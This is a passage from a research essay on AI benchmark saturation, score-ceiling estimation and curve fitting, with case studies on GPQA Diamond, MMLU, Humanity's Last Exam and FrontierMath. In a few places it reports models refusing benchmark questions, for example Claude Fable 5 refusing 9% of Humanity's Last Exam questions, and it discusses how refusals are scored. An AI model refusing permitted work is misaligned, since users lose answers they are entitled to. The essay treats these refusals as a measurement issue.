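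The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Under the most lenient rule, 14 of the 18 models scored 100%, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored only 84% on a single try. The scoring rule therefore determines whether a chart shows a finished benchmark or one with plenty of room for improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra scores much higher on the strictest rule than its single-try score of 97.8% would suggest, because its mistakes cluster on a few questions. If they were scattered at random, it would score only about 70%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on this rule came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

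If all the questions were sound, a perfectly reliable model would score 100% under every rule, so a stricter rule lowers the ceiling only when the test has faults. If 6% of the answer keys were wrong, at random, the ceiling would be 94% for a single try but 78% under the strictest rule, because all four questions in a family would need a correct key. Under the most lenient rule, it would stay very close to 100%.

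In one family of four spatial questions, a single variant accounted for most of the errors. Fifteen of the 18 models failed it, and it drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions. The family had passed the team's audit. The variant may simply be hard, or it may have a fault that the reviewers missed, and the pattern of answers isn't enough to tell which. If it is faulty, the single-try ceiling would fall by 0.2 percentage points and the strictest ceiling by 0.7.

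Scores also depend on less visible choices about grading and test setup. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, and counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4% under the strictest rule. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the test configuration. Popular testing libraries differ in prompt wording and in temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

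### When the best models can no longer be told apart

People often call a benchmark saturated once scores get close to 100%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a different test, which asks whether the benchmark can still separate the best models. Their index compares the score of the top model, s₁, with that of the fifth, s₅, on a benchmark with n questions:

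SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is an estimate of the noise in the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 times SE. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. SE is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

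The formula divides by √n, whereas an ordinary standard error divides by n, so it treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions. Akhtar and colleagues used √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would have left the largest with almost no noise. The last column of the table shows that this choice has a large effect.

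| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Published index | Index with an ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

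Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which came from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties. The study examined how 14 of these properties related to saturation, including age, size, language, answer format and how the questions were written. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or higher for 14 of those 29.

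The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from an index that sorts them into five bands, and the bands are sensitive to the choice of standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

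The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap when there are more questions. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests. Rising capability alone would produce the same pattern, since models have had more time to improve on them.

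Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and ARC-AGI was among those still unsaturated. Hidden test sets made no detectable difference. Akhtar and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that hiding the test set keeps a benchmark useful, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out even a large benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average.

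None of this shows that a score curve has reached its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires the top models to be near the ceiling, but in practice they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model always meets that condition. LiveBench gets a saturation index of 0.99 even though its best models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, meaning that the models have similar scores but the task is not finished.

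Top scores can bunch together well below a benchmark's ceiling, as they did on GPQA Diamond. The top five scores in the study ran from 82.9% to 87.7%. With the test's 198 questions, the formula gives an index of 0.88, well inside the saturated range. The record has since risen to 96.3%. The index correctly reflected how close the top five scores were, but a forecaster who had set the ceiling at 88% would have been at least eight points too low.

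### What solved tasks still reveal

The way models solve a benchmark's tasks might still distinguish them when their scores no longer do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea by simulating saturation with past results. For each half-year, the researchers took the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and treated them as a saturated benchmark. They then tried to predict how capable newer models were on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts in which those models had solved the easy ones. The transcripts could include a model's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer.

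Correct answers still contain information about which model is stronger. In the best method, a language model compared the transcripts of two models at a time. This cut the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26 for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Scoring transcripts one by one did much worse, as did measuring simple features such as length.

The factor of 5.3 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The baseline assigned every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which assumes no progress. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. The gain was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

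| Domain | Error of the baseline | Error of pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, which companies often keep private. Removing it more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without it, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

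The method failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and the method had only older models for comparison. In mathematics, its average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three conventional ones. The method underestimated every reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the capability scale. Hiding the reasoning removed only about half of the error. Someone relying on transcripts at the time would have missed much of an unusually large jump in ability.

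## What an unfinished curve can reveal

Few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of how many questions are faulty, so forecasters often estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores. The fitted ceiling is unreliable until the scores have clearly started to level off, because curves with very different ceilings can be almost identical before then.

### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

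With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of A, the logistic formula is

score(t) = A / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 barely changes the result:

score(t) ≈ A · exp(k(t − t0)) = [A · exp(−k·t0)] · exp(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth at rate k. The ceiling A and the midpoint t0 appear only inside the square brackets, so early scores can determine the bracket's value but not A or t0 separately. A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can give the same early curve.

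For a benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at year 3 and k = 1, the bracketed term equals 4.98. With a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint at year 2.49 and the same k, it equals 4.97. The last column of the table keeps the 60% ceiling but lets k change as well.

| Year | Ceiling 100, k = 1, midpoint 3 | Ceiling 60, k = 1, midpoint 2.49 | Ceiling 60, k = 1.15, midpoint 2.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
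| 1 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 55.5 | 57.7 |

With k fixed at 1, the two curves differ by 0.1 points in year 0, 4 points in year 2 and 33 points in year 5. On a 500-task benchmark, a score of 27% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a forecaster who knew k would get a first hint of the ceiling in year 2. But forecasters usually have to estimate k from the same scores. When k can vary, a curve with a ceiling of 60% stays within 0.3 points of the true scores for the first three rows but misses the year 5 score by 30 points.

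In early data, the ceiling shows only in how far scores fall short of exponential growth. As a share of the exponential, this shortfall equals the score divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the shortfall is 5% when the score is 5% and does not reach 50% until the curve's midpoint.

Collecting more early points may not solve the problem. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits a curve that levels off to the progress of small language models as they learned to reason more steps ahead. For the two models furthest from levelling off, the fits gave a good lower limit for the ceiling but a poor upper one, even though one of the two had 244 data points. Estimates of a ceiling are often lopsided in this way because the ceiling can't be far below scores already reached, but early scores can't rule out a much higher one.

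### How large the errors are

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same error limit with 95% confidence. At either confidence level, if the estimated ceiling is 80%, the true ceiling could be anywhere from 64% to 96%.

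This rule is also hard to apply in advance. A score of 27% in year 2 of the example is about a quarter of the way to a ceiling of 100% but 45% of the way to a ceiling of 60%. Without knowing the ceiling, a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) reports a smaller simulation with a true ceiling of 1. Each data set had 16 points with random errors of about 0.05, and the data sets differed only in how far along the curve their points went.

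| Share of the ceiling reached by the end of the data | Range of estimated ceilings |
|---|---|
| 12% | No answer |
| 50% | No answer |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

In the top two rows, the software failed to settle on a curve. A reader who tried a different method got an answer, but the ceiling was still poorly determined. The simulation is a somewhat harsh test, since errors of 0.05 are larger than the true values at the far left of the curve, and the ranges show the worst fits instead of typical ones. Still, even when the data reached 88% of the true ceiling, some estimates of it were 70% too high.

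Estimates can become quite precise once most of the curve is visible. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to cumulative US oil production by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the stated uncertainty in the ceiling is only 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

Fitting programs also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis warned of this and tried to compensate by fitting the same data with several weightings and keeping the highest reasonable answer, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

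Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied this bias in the Bass model, an S-curve that marketers use to predict how many people will adopt a new product. The estimated ceiling was often close to the latest observation. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for every 10% increase in the number of adopters so far. If a benchmark behaved the same way, an increase in the record from 50% to 55% would raise an estimated ceiling of 70% to about 73.5%. Even in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. Adding free parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates drift more.

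People can make a similar mistake without software. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts yearly forecasts that solar power's growth was about to level out, although it kept growing.

Modis trusted logistic forecasts despite these errors because he saw logistic growth as a natural law for anything that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. Benchmark scores do not multiply, and their S-shape comes largely from how difficulty is spread across tasks. That spread can take many forms, so there is less reason to trust a logistic curve beyond the data.

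### Comparing rival curves

The simplest way to compare curves is by in-sample error, the average squared distance between a curve and the scores used to fit it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses this measure to choose a sigmoid for METR's time horizons. But a more flexible curve can usually fit the existing points more closely, whether or not it predicts new ones. In the example above, the curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% would have almost the same in-sample error.

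The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises a curve for each number that the software adjusts to fit it. For a least-squares fit, it is

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2m

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and m is the number of adjusted values, including one for the size of the noise. The curve with the lowest AIC wins. A straight line has m = 3 and a logistic with a free floor and ceiling has m = 5, so the logistic starts with a handicap of 4.

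With few points, this penalty is too small, and AIC tends to choose curves that are too flexible. The corrected version, AICc, adds another term:

AICc = AIC + 2m(m + 1)/(n − m − 1)

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* cites a rule of thumb that analysts should use the correction when they have fewer than 40 points per parameter. For a logistic with m = 5, the threshold is 200 points, far more than any frontier record has.

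| Points in the record | Correction for a straight line | Correction for a logistic | Logistic's total handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

With ten points, the logistic must reduce the straight line's sum of squared errors by more than 33% to beat it on AIC, and by more than 78% to beat it on AICc, which corrects AIC for small samples. Krakauer used AIC. Using AICc would reverse the logistic's narrow win on MMLU, whose record has seven points.

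That would show that seven points are too few to justify five adjusted values, not that MMLU scores follow a straight line, which would eventually pass 100%. As a rule of thumb, *The Rules of Human T Cell Fate in vivo* treats an AICc difference below 2 as too small to support the winning curve, 6 as sufficient, and more than 10 as grounds for confidence. Both criteria only rank the curves being compared, so the winner may still fit badly.

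A holdout test is more direct because it fits the curve to earlier scores and checks its predictions against later ones. Ho and colleagues instead held out scores at random when they cross-validated the sigmoid and the clipped line, so they mostly tested how well the curves fill gaps. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports a similar test on 117 curves, in which one point was held out at a time, but never the first or last. Such tests are useful, but they can't show whether a curve fitted to early scores correctly predicts the ceiling.

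A record with eight points leaves perhaps two or three for a holdout test, so one successful forecast is weak evidence. Forecasters need to pool many benchmarks and compare the sigmoid with simple alternatives, such as a straight line capped at 100%. They may also do better by averaging several curves than by picking one. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, compared 29 growth models on simulated data, grouping the models by when their steepest point occurs. The right group was easier to identify than the best model, and combined forecasts tended to beat individual ones.

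### The scale decides which scores count

Analysts can fit a curve to raw percentages, their logarithms or their logits, and the choice determines which data points influence the fit most. The table shows the size of a one-percentage-point change on each scale.

| Change in score | Raw points | Natural logarithm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1 | 0.405 | 0.416 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
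| 97% to 98% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.416 |

Because least squares minimises squared errors, a one-point miss near either end of the logit scale counts about 100 times as much as one in the middle. On the logarithmic scale, a miss at 2% counts about 400 times as much as one at 50%, so the earliest and weakest models largely determine the curve. A fit to the raw scores gives a one-point miss the same weight anywhere on the scale. Scores of exactly 0% have no logarithm or logit, and scores of 100% have no logit, so analysts have to drop or adjust them.

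None of the three scales automatically weights scores by their precision. On a 500-task benchmark, the standard error in logits is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 2% or 98%. An ordinary logit fit doesn't account for this difference, so the noisiest scores influence the curve most. A better method is to model the number of solved tasks directly, which weights each score according to its expected noise, and to allow for differences between test setups.

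The scale also affects measures of fit. The line through SWE-bench Verified logits in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* has an R² of 0.78, so it explains 78% of the variation in logits, not in percentage scores. A fair comparison between curves requires converting all their predictions back to percentages or using a likelihood for the original scores. Comparing the AIC of a raw fit directly with that of a logit fit is meaningless because the errors are in different units.

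### Why frontier records are especially hard to fit

A frontier record has few points, and they are not fully independent. The nine SWE-bench Verified records set between April and October 2024 provide much less information about the shape of a curve than nine records spread over its whole length would.

Lucky scores raise the record more as the number of models grows. Suppose five equally good models would each average 50%, with random errors of about 2 points. The best of the five will average about 52.3%. With ten such models, the best will average 53.1%, so the record rises even though capability has not. Random errors are smaller near 0% and 100%, so luck inflates the middle of the curve more than the top and makes the curve seem to bend slightly early.

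King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) show in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that this kind of dependence can be misleading. They simulated 500 epidemics at each of three noise levels and fitted a standard model to either the weekly cases or the running total. The running totals were smoother and seemed to give more precise results. But their intervals, which should have contained the true rate of spread 99% of the time, did so only about 25% of the time, because an error in one week carried over into every later total.

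The 25% figure does not apply directly to a frontier record, because a frontier record is a running maximum, not a running total. But methods that assume independent errors will still overstate the precision of their estimates. The 2.8% uncertainty for American oil may be too small for the same reason, since that curve used cumulative production.

Keeping only new records also hides any pause since the last one. If no model has beaten the record for nine months, the fit has no data from those months. Repeating the record every month would show the pause, but it would also add nine points that look like new evidence. A better approach is to fit all the dated scores with a statistical model that separates the frontier from weaker systems.

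The choice of benchmarks also adds bias. Krakauer notes that test designers know what current models can do, and that AI companies then optimise for the tests they know. New benchmarks tend to appear when scores on the old ones are close to the maximum. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, the language test GLUE could separate models for about two years and MMLU for about four. A designer who wants a useful successor will look for tasks that models mostly fail but may soon solve, which makes a rapid rise in scores likely. Tests whose scores barely move are less likely to appear in a collection of famous score curves. If an analyst includes only benchmarks on which scores rose from below 20% to above 80%, nearly all the curves will look roughly S-shaped.

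Ho and colleagues tested part of this concern by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading AI company had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Estimates of capability were slightly higher with the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. So optimisation may not distort their overall scale much, though it could still make scores on a particular benchmark rise faster.

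### An audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and includes 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 have downloadable weights. It also includes 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. Costa asked five questions about this evidence:

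- Is it clear what the forecast is about and which population it covers?
- Do enough systems have data on both the predictor and the outcome?
- Have analysts linked different versions of a benchmark, or simply joined their scores together?
- Does the record include the test setup and the resources that the model could use?
- Does the stated uncertainty account for shared sources and a lack of independent replication?

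The evidence on the second question was poor because only seven systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample, and none of the 35 open systems had a time horizon. These gaps are a serious problem for forecasts based on compute but not for a plot of scores against release dates.

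Costa also checked whether scores keep the same meaning when a benchmark changes. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon measure. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean the new version changes every time horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.21, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times on the new one. Combining results from the two versions without an adjustment could make progress seem to speed up.

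For MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope depended on the scale. Across six systems, it was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in raw scores and 1.98 in logarithms. The logit result suggests that MMLU-Pro is harder by a constant amount, while the other two suggest that it also spreads models further apart. Six systems are too few to settle this. Costa calculated that the two comparisons could reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference was about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

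The evidence also came from few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. This figure probably overstates METR's share of the evidence, because 26 systems had time horizons at both a 50% and an 80% success rate, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Even then, many of the results would share tasks and methods, so they could also share errors.

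Costa chose the systems partly to study compute and capability, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI evaluations. Costa also did not fit sigmoids or test past forecasts. The audit shows that the data often don't support a forecast's precision, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

### Tests for a claimed sigmoid

Costa's list of what a forecast should report includes the benchmark version, the test setup and a holdout test with rules fixed in advance. Together with the problems of curve fitting, it suggests several tests for a claim that a sigmoid fits a benchmark well:

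1. All the scores come from one benchmark version, with comparable scaffolds and scoring rules, or the analyst has linked the versions using systems that took both.
2. The floor and ceiling have support from outside the curve, such as the guessing rate and an audit of the questions. If the ceiling comes from the fit, the forecast gives its full range, including high values.
3. The sigmoid beats a straight line, a clipped line and an asymmetric S-curve by a clear margin on AICc, using the same scores and the same scale.
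4. The estimated ceiling and midpoint stay roughly the same when the analyst removes any one score, changes the fitting scale or adds later results.
5. Curves fitted at several past dates predict later records better than simple alternatives do, and about 90% of the results fall within the 90% intervals.
6. The analyst chose the benchmarks by a rule set before looking at their curves, and the sample includes tests on which scores stayed low or rose without an S-shape.

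## Knowledge and reasoning scores over time

Krakauer fitted two sigmoids and a straight line to the same frontier records, which allows a direct comparison of the curves. The five benchmarks are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from the developers' own reports.

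### Three curves on five records

The table gives each curve's AIC, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Best curve and its ceiling | Straight line | Logistic | Gompertz | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Logistic, 92% | 29.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 8 |
| MMLU | Logistic, 94% | 27.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 7 |
| HumanEval | Gompertz, 104% | 37.0 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 10 |
| MATH | Straight line, no ceiling | 36.0 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 9 |
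| GSM8K | Straight line, no ceiling | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 10 |

Most of these margins are small. The logistic beats the line by 1.1 on MMLU but loses to it by 0.8 on GSM8K. On HumanEval, the Gompertz beats the logistic by 1.1 and the line by 2.3, but its fitted ceiling is 104%, higher than any model could score. Krakauer takes this to mean that HumanEval has not saturated yet. It could just as well mean that ten records are too few to estimate the ceiling.

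Only GPQA Diamond clearly favours an S-curve over a straight line, by 12.9. If Krakauer used the usual least-squares formula, these values imply a typical error of less than 2 percentage points for the logistic and 4 to 5 for the line. The Gompertz is only 0.1 behind the logistic, though, so the data support a curve but don't distinguish between the two S-curves. The Gompertz will usually give a higher ceiling because it flattens more slowly.

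On MATH, the logistic's AIC is 7.5 higher than the straight line's, which is a larger gap than should be possible. A logistic with a free floor and ceiling can match a straight line almost perfectly if the floor and ceiling are far apart and the data cover only the middle of the curve. Its AIC should therefore be at most about 4 higher, which is the penalty for its two extra parameters. Either the software limited the curve, perhaps by capping the ceiling, or it stopped before finding the best fit. The line's lower AIC on MATH is thus weaker evidence against a sigmoid than it looks.

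### The correction for small samples

AICc, the small-sample correction to AIC, depends on whether the size of the noise counts as a parameter. Counting it is standard for least-squares fits, but some software leaves it out. The next table shows both versions for Krakauer's values, using the better of the two S-curves each time.

| Benchmark | S-curve, noise not counted | Line, noise not counted | S-curve, noise counted | Line, noise counted |
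|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 30.0 | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 52.3 | 45.2 | 59.3 | 47.5 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.0 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 35.6 |

The line now beats the logistic on four of the five benchmarks, whether or not the noise is counted as a parameter. The logistic wins only on GPQA Diamond, and only if the noise is not counted. Its lead there is a narrow 2.0, and it loses by 11.1 if the noise is counted.

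As with MMLU, the straight line beats the logistic on GPQA Diamond mostly because there are so few records. But on GPQA Diamond, it helps to set the logistic's floor at the 25% guessing rate instead of estimating it. This removes one parameter and, if the fit gets no worse, lowers the logistic's AICc (counting the noise as a parameter) from 46.7 to about 28.0, below the line's 35.6. The logistic's AICc would still be lower than the line's even if fixing the floor doubled the squared errors. There is therefore a decent case for an S-shape on GPQA Diamond, but it depends on the guessing rate as well as the scores.

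### Fitted ceilings and later scores

Reported scores on GPQA Diamond have exceeded the 92% ceiling. *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's collection of developer-reported scores, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% on 11 December 2025, four months before Krakauer's paper came out. The record then rose to 93.8% and 94.3% in February 2026 and 94.4% in March.

A margin of a point or two is open to doubt when it rests on developers' own figures. Epoch AI found no significant difference between such figures and its own GPQA runs for any of the top models it checked, but its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could easily have missed an exaggeration that small. Independent results are more convincing. The best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* is 95.45%, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

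On a 198-question test, a ceiling of 92% means that models will never answer about 16 questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven. The forecast was off by only 4 percentage points, which would be close enough for predicting when the test would stop being useful, but it overestimated the number of questions models would never answer correctly by more than a factor of two.

Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September, calling it saturated. Records of future scores will probably be incomplete, so the true ceiling may never become clear.

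MMLU has a fitted ceiling of 94%, and o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several frontier models have scored above 90%, and that developers published no MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The paper cautions that developers may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing as well as saturation. Whatever the reason, the 94% ceiling can't be checked without MMLU scores for newer models.

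Straight lines have a problem too, because scores can't exceed 100%. Krakauer also fitted a trend to all the models' scores, not just the records, and found gains of 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. At 34 points a year, a score goes from 0% to 100% in under three years. The best score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, has already reached 99.2%, so a line with that slope can no longer fit.

### Humanity's Last Exam is still climbing

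Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be much harder to saturate. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an online summary of the test, describes 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, designed to be too hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the test launched in January 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) lists 8.3% as the best launch score, achieved by o1, an early reasoning model.

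*OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that 26% score for an agent that searches the web and works through what it finds. GPT-5 later scored 25.3% on the test's leaderboard, apparently without tools. Combining both results in one record would show a jump in February 2025 and then no progress from GPT-5, although the two systems took the test under different conditions.

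Tools still raise the scores of stronger models. In the June 2026 figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, Claude Mythos 5 scores 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, and GPT-5.5 rises from 41.4% to 52.2%. The table below therefore leaves out the deep research agent and the other results with tools. Its last score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

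| Date | Model | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.3% | −2.40 |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | −0.06 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 0.36 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | 1.06 |

The raw score rose by about 38 points a year up to February 2026 and about 35 points a year after that, so the curve has hardly bent even though the score is now well past 50%. In logits, the pace fell from about 2.2 a year to 1.5.

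These figures allow a very small holdout test. A logistic curve from 0% to 100% fitted through the first two scores predicts 83% for November 2026. A straight line through the same scores predicts 77%, which is closer to the actual 74.3%. A logistic curve with a lower ceiling could do better, but two points can't determine that ceiling. The Humanity's Last Exam scores are therefore consistent with an S-curve, but using one has not improved predictions so far.

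The test's creators forecast progress fairly well without fitting a curve. At launch, they considered it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The record was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026, so they were probably a few months too optimistic.

None of these scores is exact to within a few points. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.3% at maximum reasoning effort, 68.9% one setting lower and 66.2% two settings lower. That 8-point spread equals almost three months of progress at the recent rate. Refusals also affect scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in June and scored 53%. If those refusals counted as failures, the model got 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the 59.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights. For Fable 5.2's score, a second model answered any questions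 that Fable 5.2 declined.

### FrontierMath jumped, and then its ceiling moved

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a research mathematician hours or days to solve. All models scored below 2% when it launched in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 25%, which no smooth curve fitted to the first scores would have predicted.

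*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how easily people misread the jump in the benchmark's scores. Elliot Glazer, its main developer, expected a model that scored 25% to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The smaller o3-mini then scored 20% with eight tries per problem and 32% with a Python tool, but it performed far below that level on olympiad problems. The rapid gains on FrontierMath did not carry over to a similar test.

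Krakauer's work on correlations between benchmarks may explain such uneven jumps. Among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, a single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. It explained 80% among models from the next six months and 64% among later ones, when reasoning models arrived. Longer reasoning seems to have helped with hard mathematics and science more than with recall. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer could not confirm a second factor statistically. If there is a second factor, one steadily rising capability can't produce all the score curves.

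The estimated ceiling on FrontierMath scores has also fallen sharply. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling near 93%. It now puts the error rate at 43% for the first version of Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest problems. A perfect model that got no credit on faulty problems would have scored about 57% on the main set, so any logistic fitted with the original ceiling assumed a maximum about 36 points too high.

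Epoch AI rescales the old scores to account for the faulty problems. If o3's problems had the same error rate, its score would rise from 25% to 44%. Earlier, when GPT-5 was among the best models, Epoch AI estimated that all existing models together, with unlimited repeated runs, could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, but the error rate seems to allow only 57%. Either the estimate was too high or models received credit on some of the faulty problems.

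*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 in June 2026, leaving 295 in the main set and 43 in Tier 4. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking changed little.

Scores on the new version had little room left to rise. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. In September OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally tests on the other 41, so a score of 98% means one problem was left unsolved.

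Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, so Anthropic's models gained at least 78 percentage points in roughly half a year. Going from 10% to 88% should take a year and a half, given the Tier 4 slope of about 0.20 on Epoch AI's capability scale and progress of 14 points a year on that scale. Anthropic's earlier models may have lagged in mathematics and then caught up, or the low score may come from the older, faulty version of the benchmark. In either case, the average pace of AI progress would have been a poor guide to this curve.

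### ARC-AGI-2 in logits

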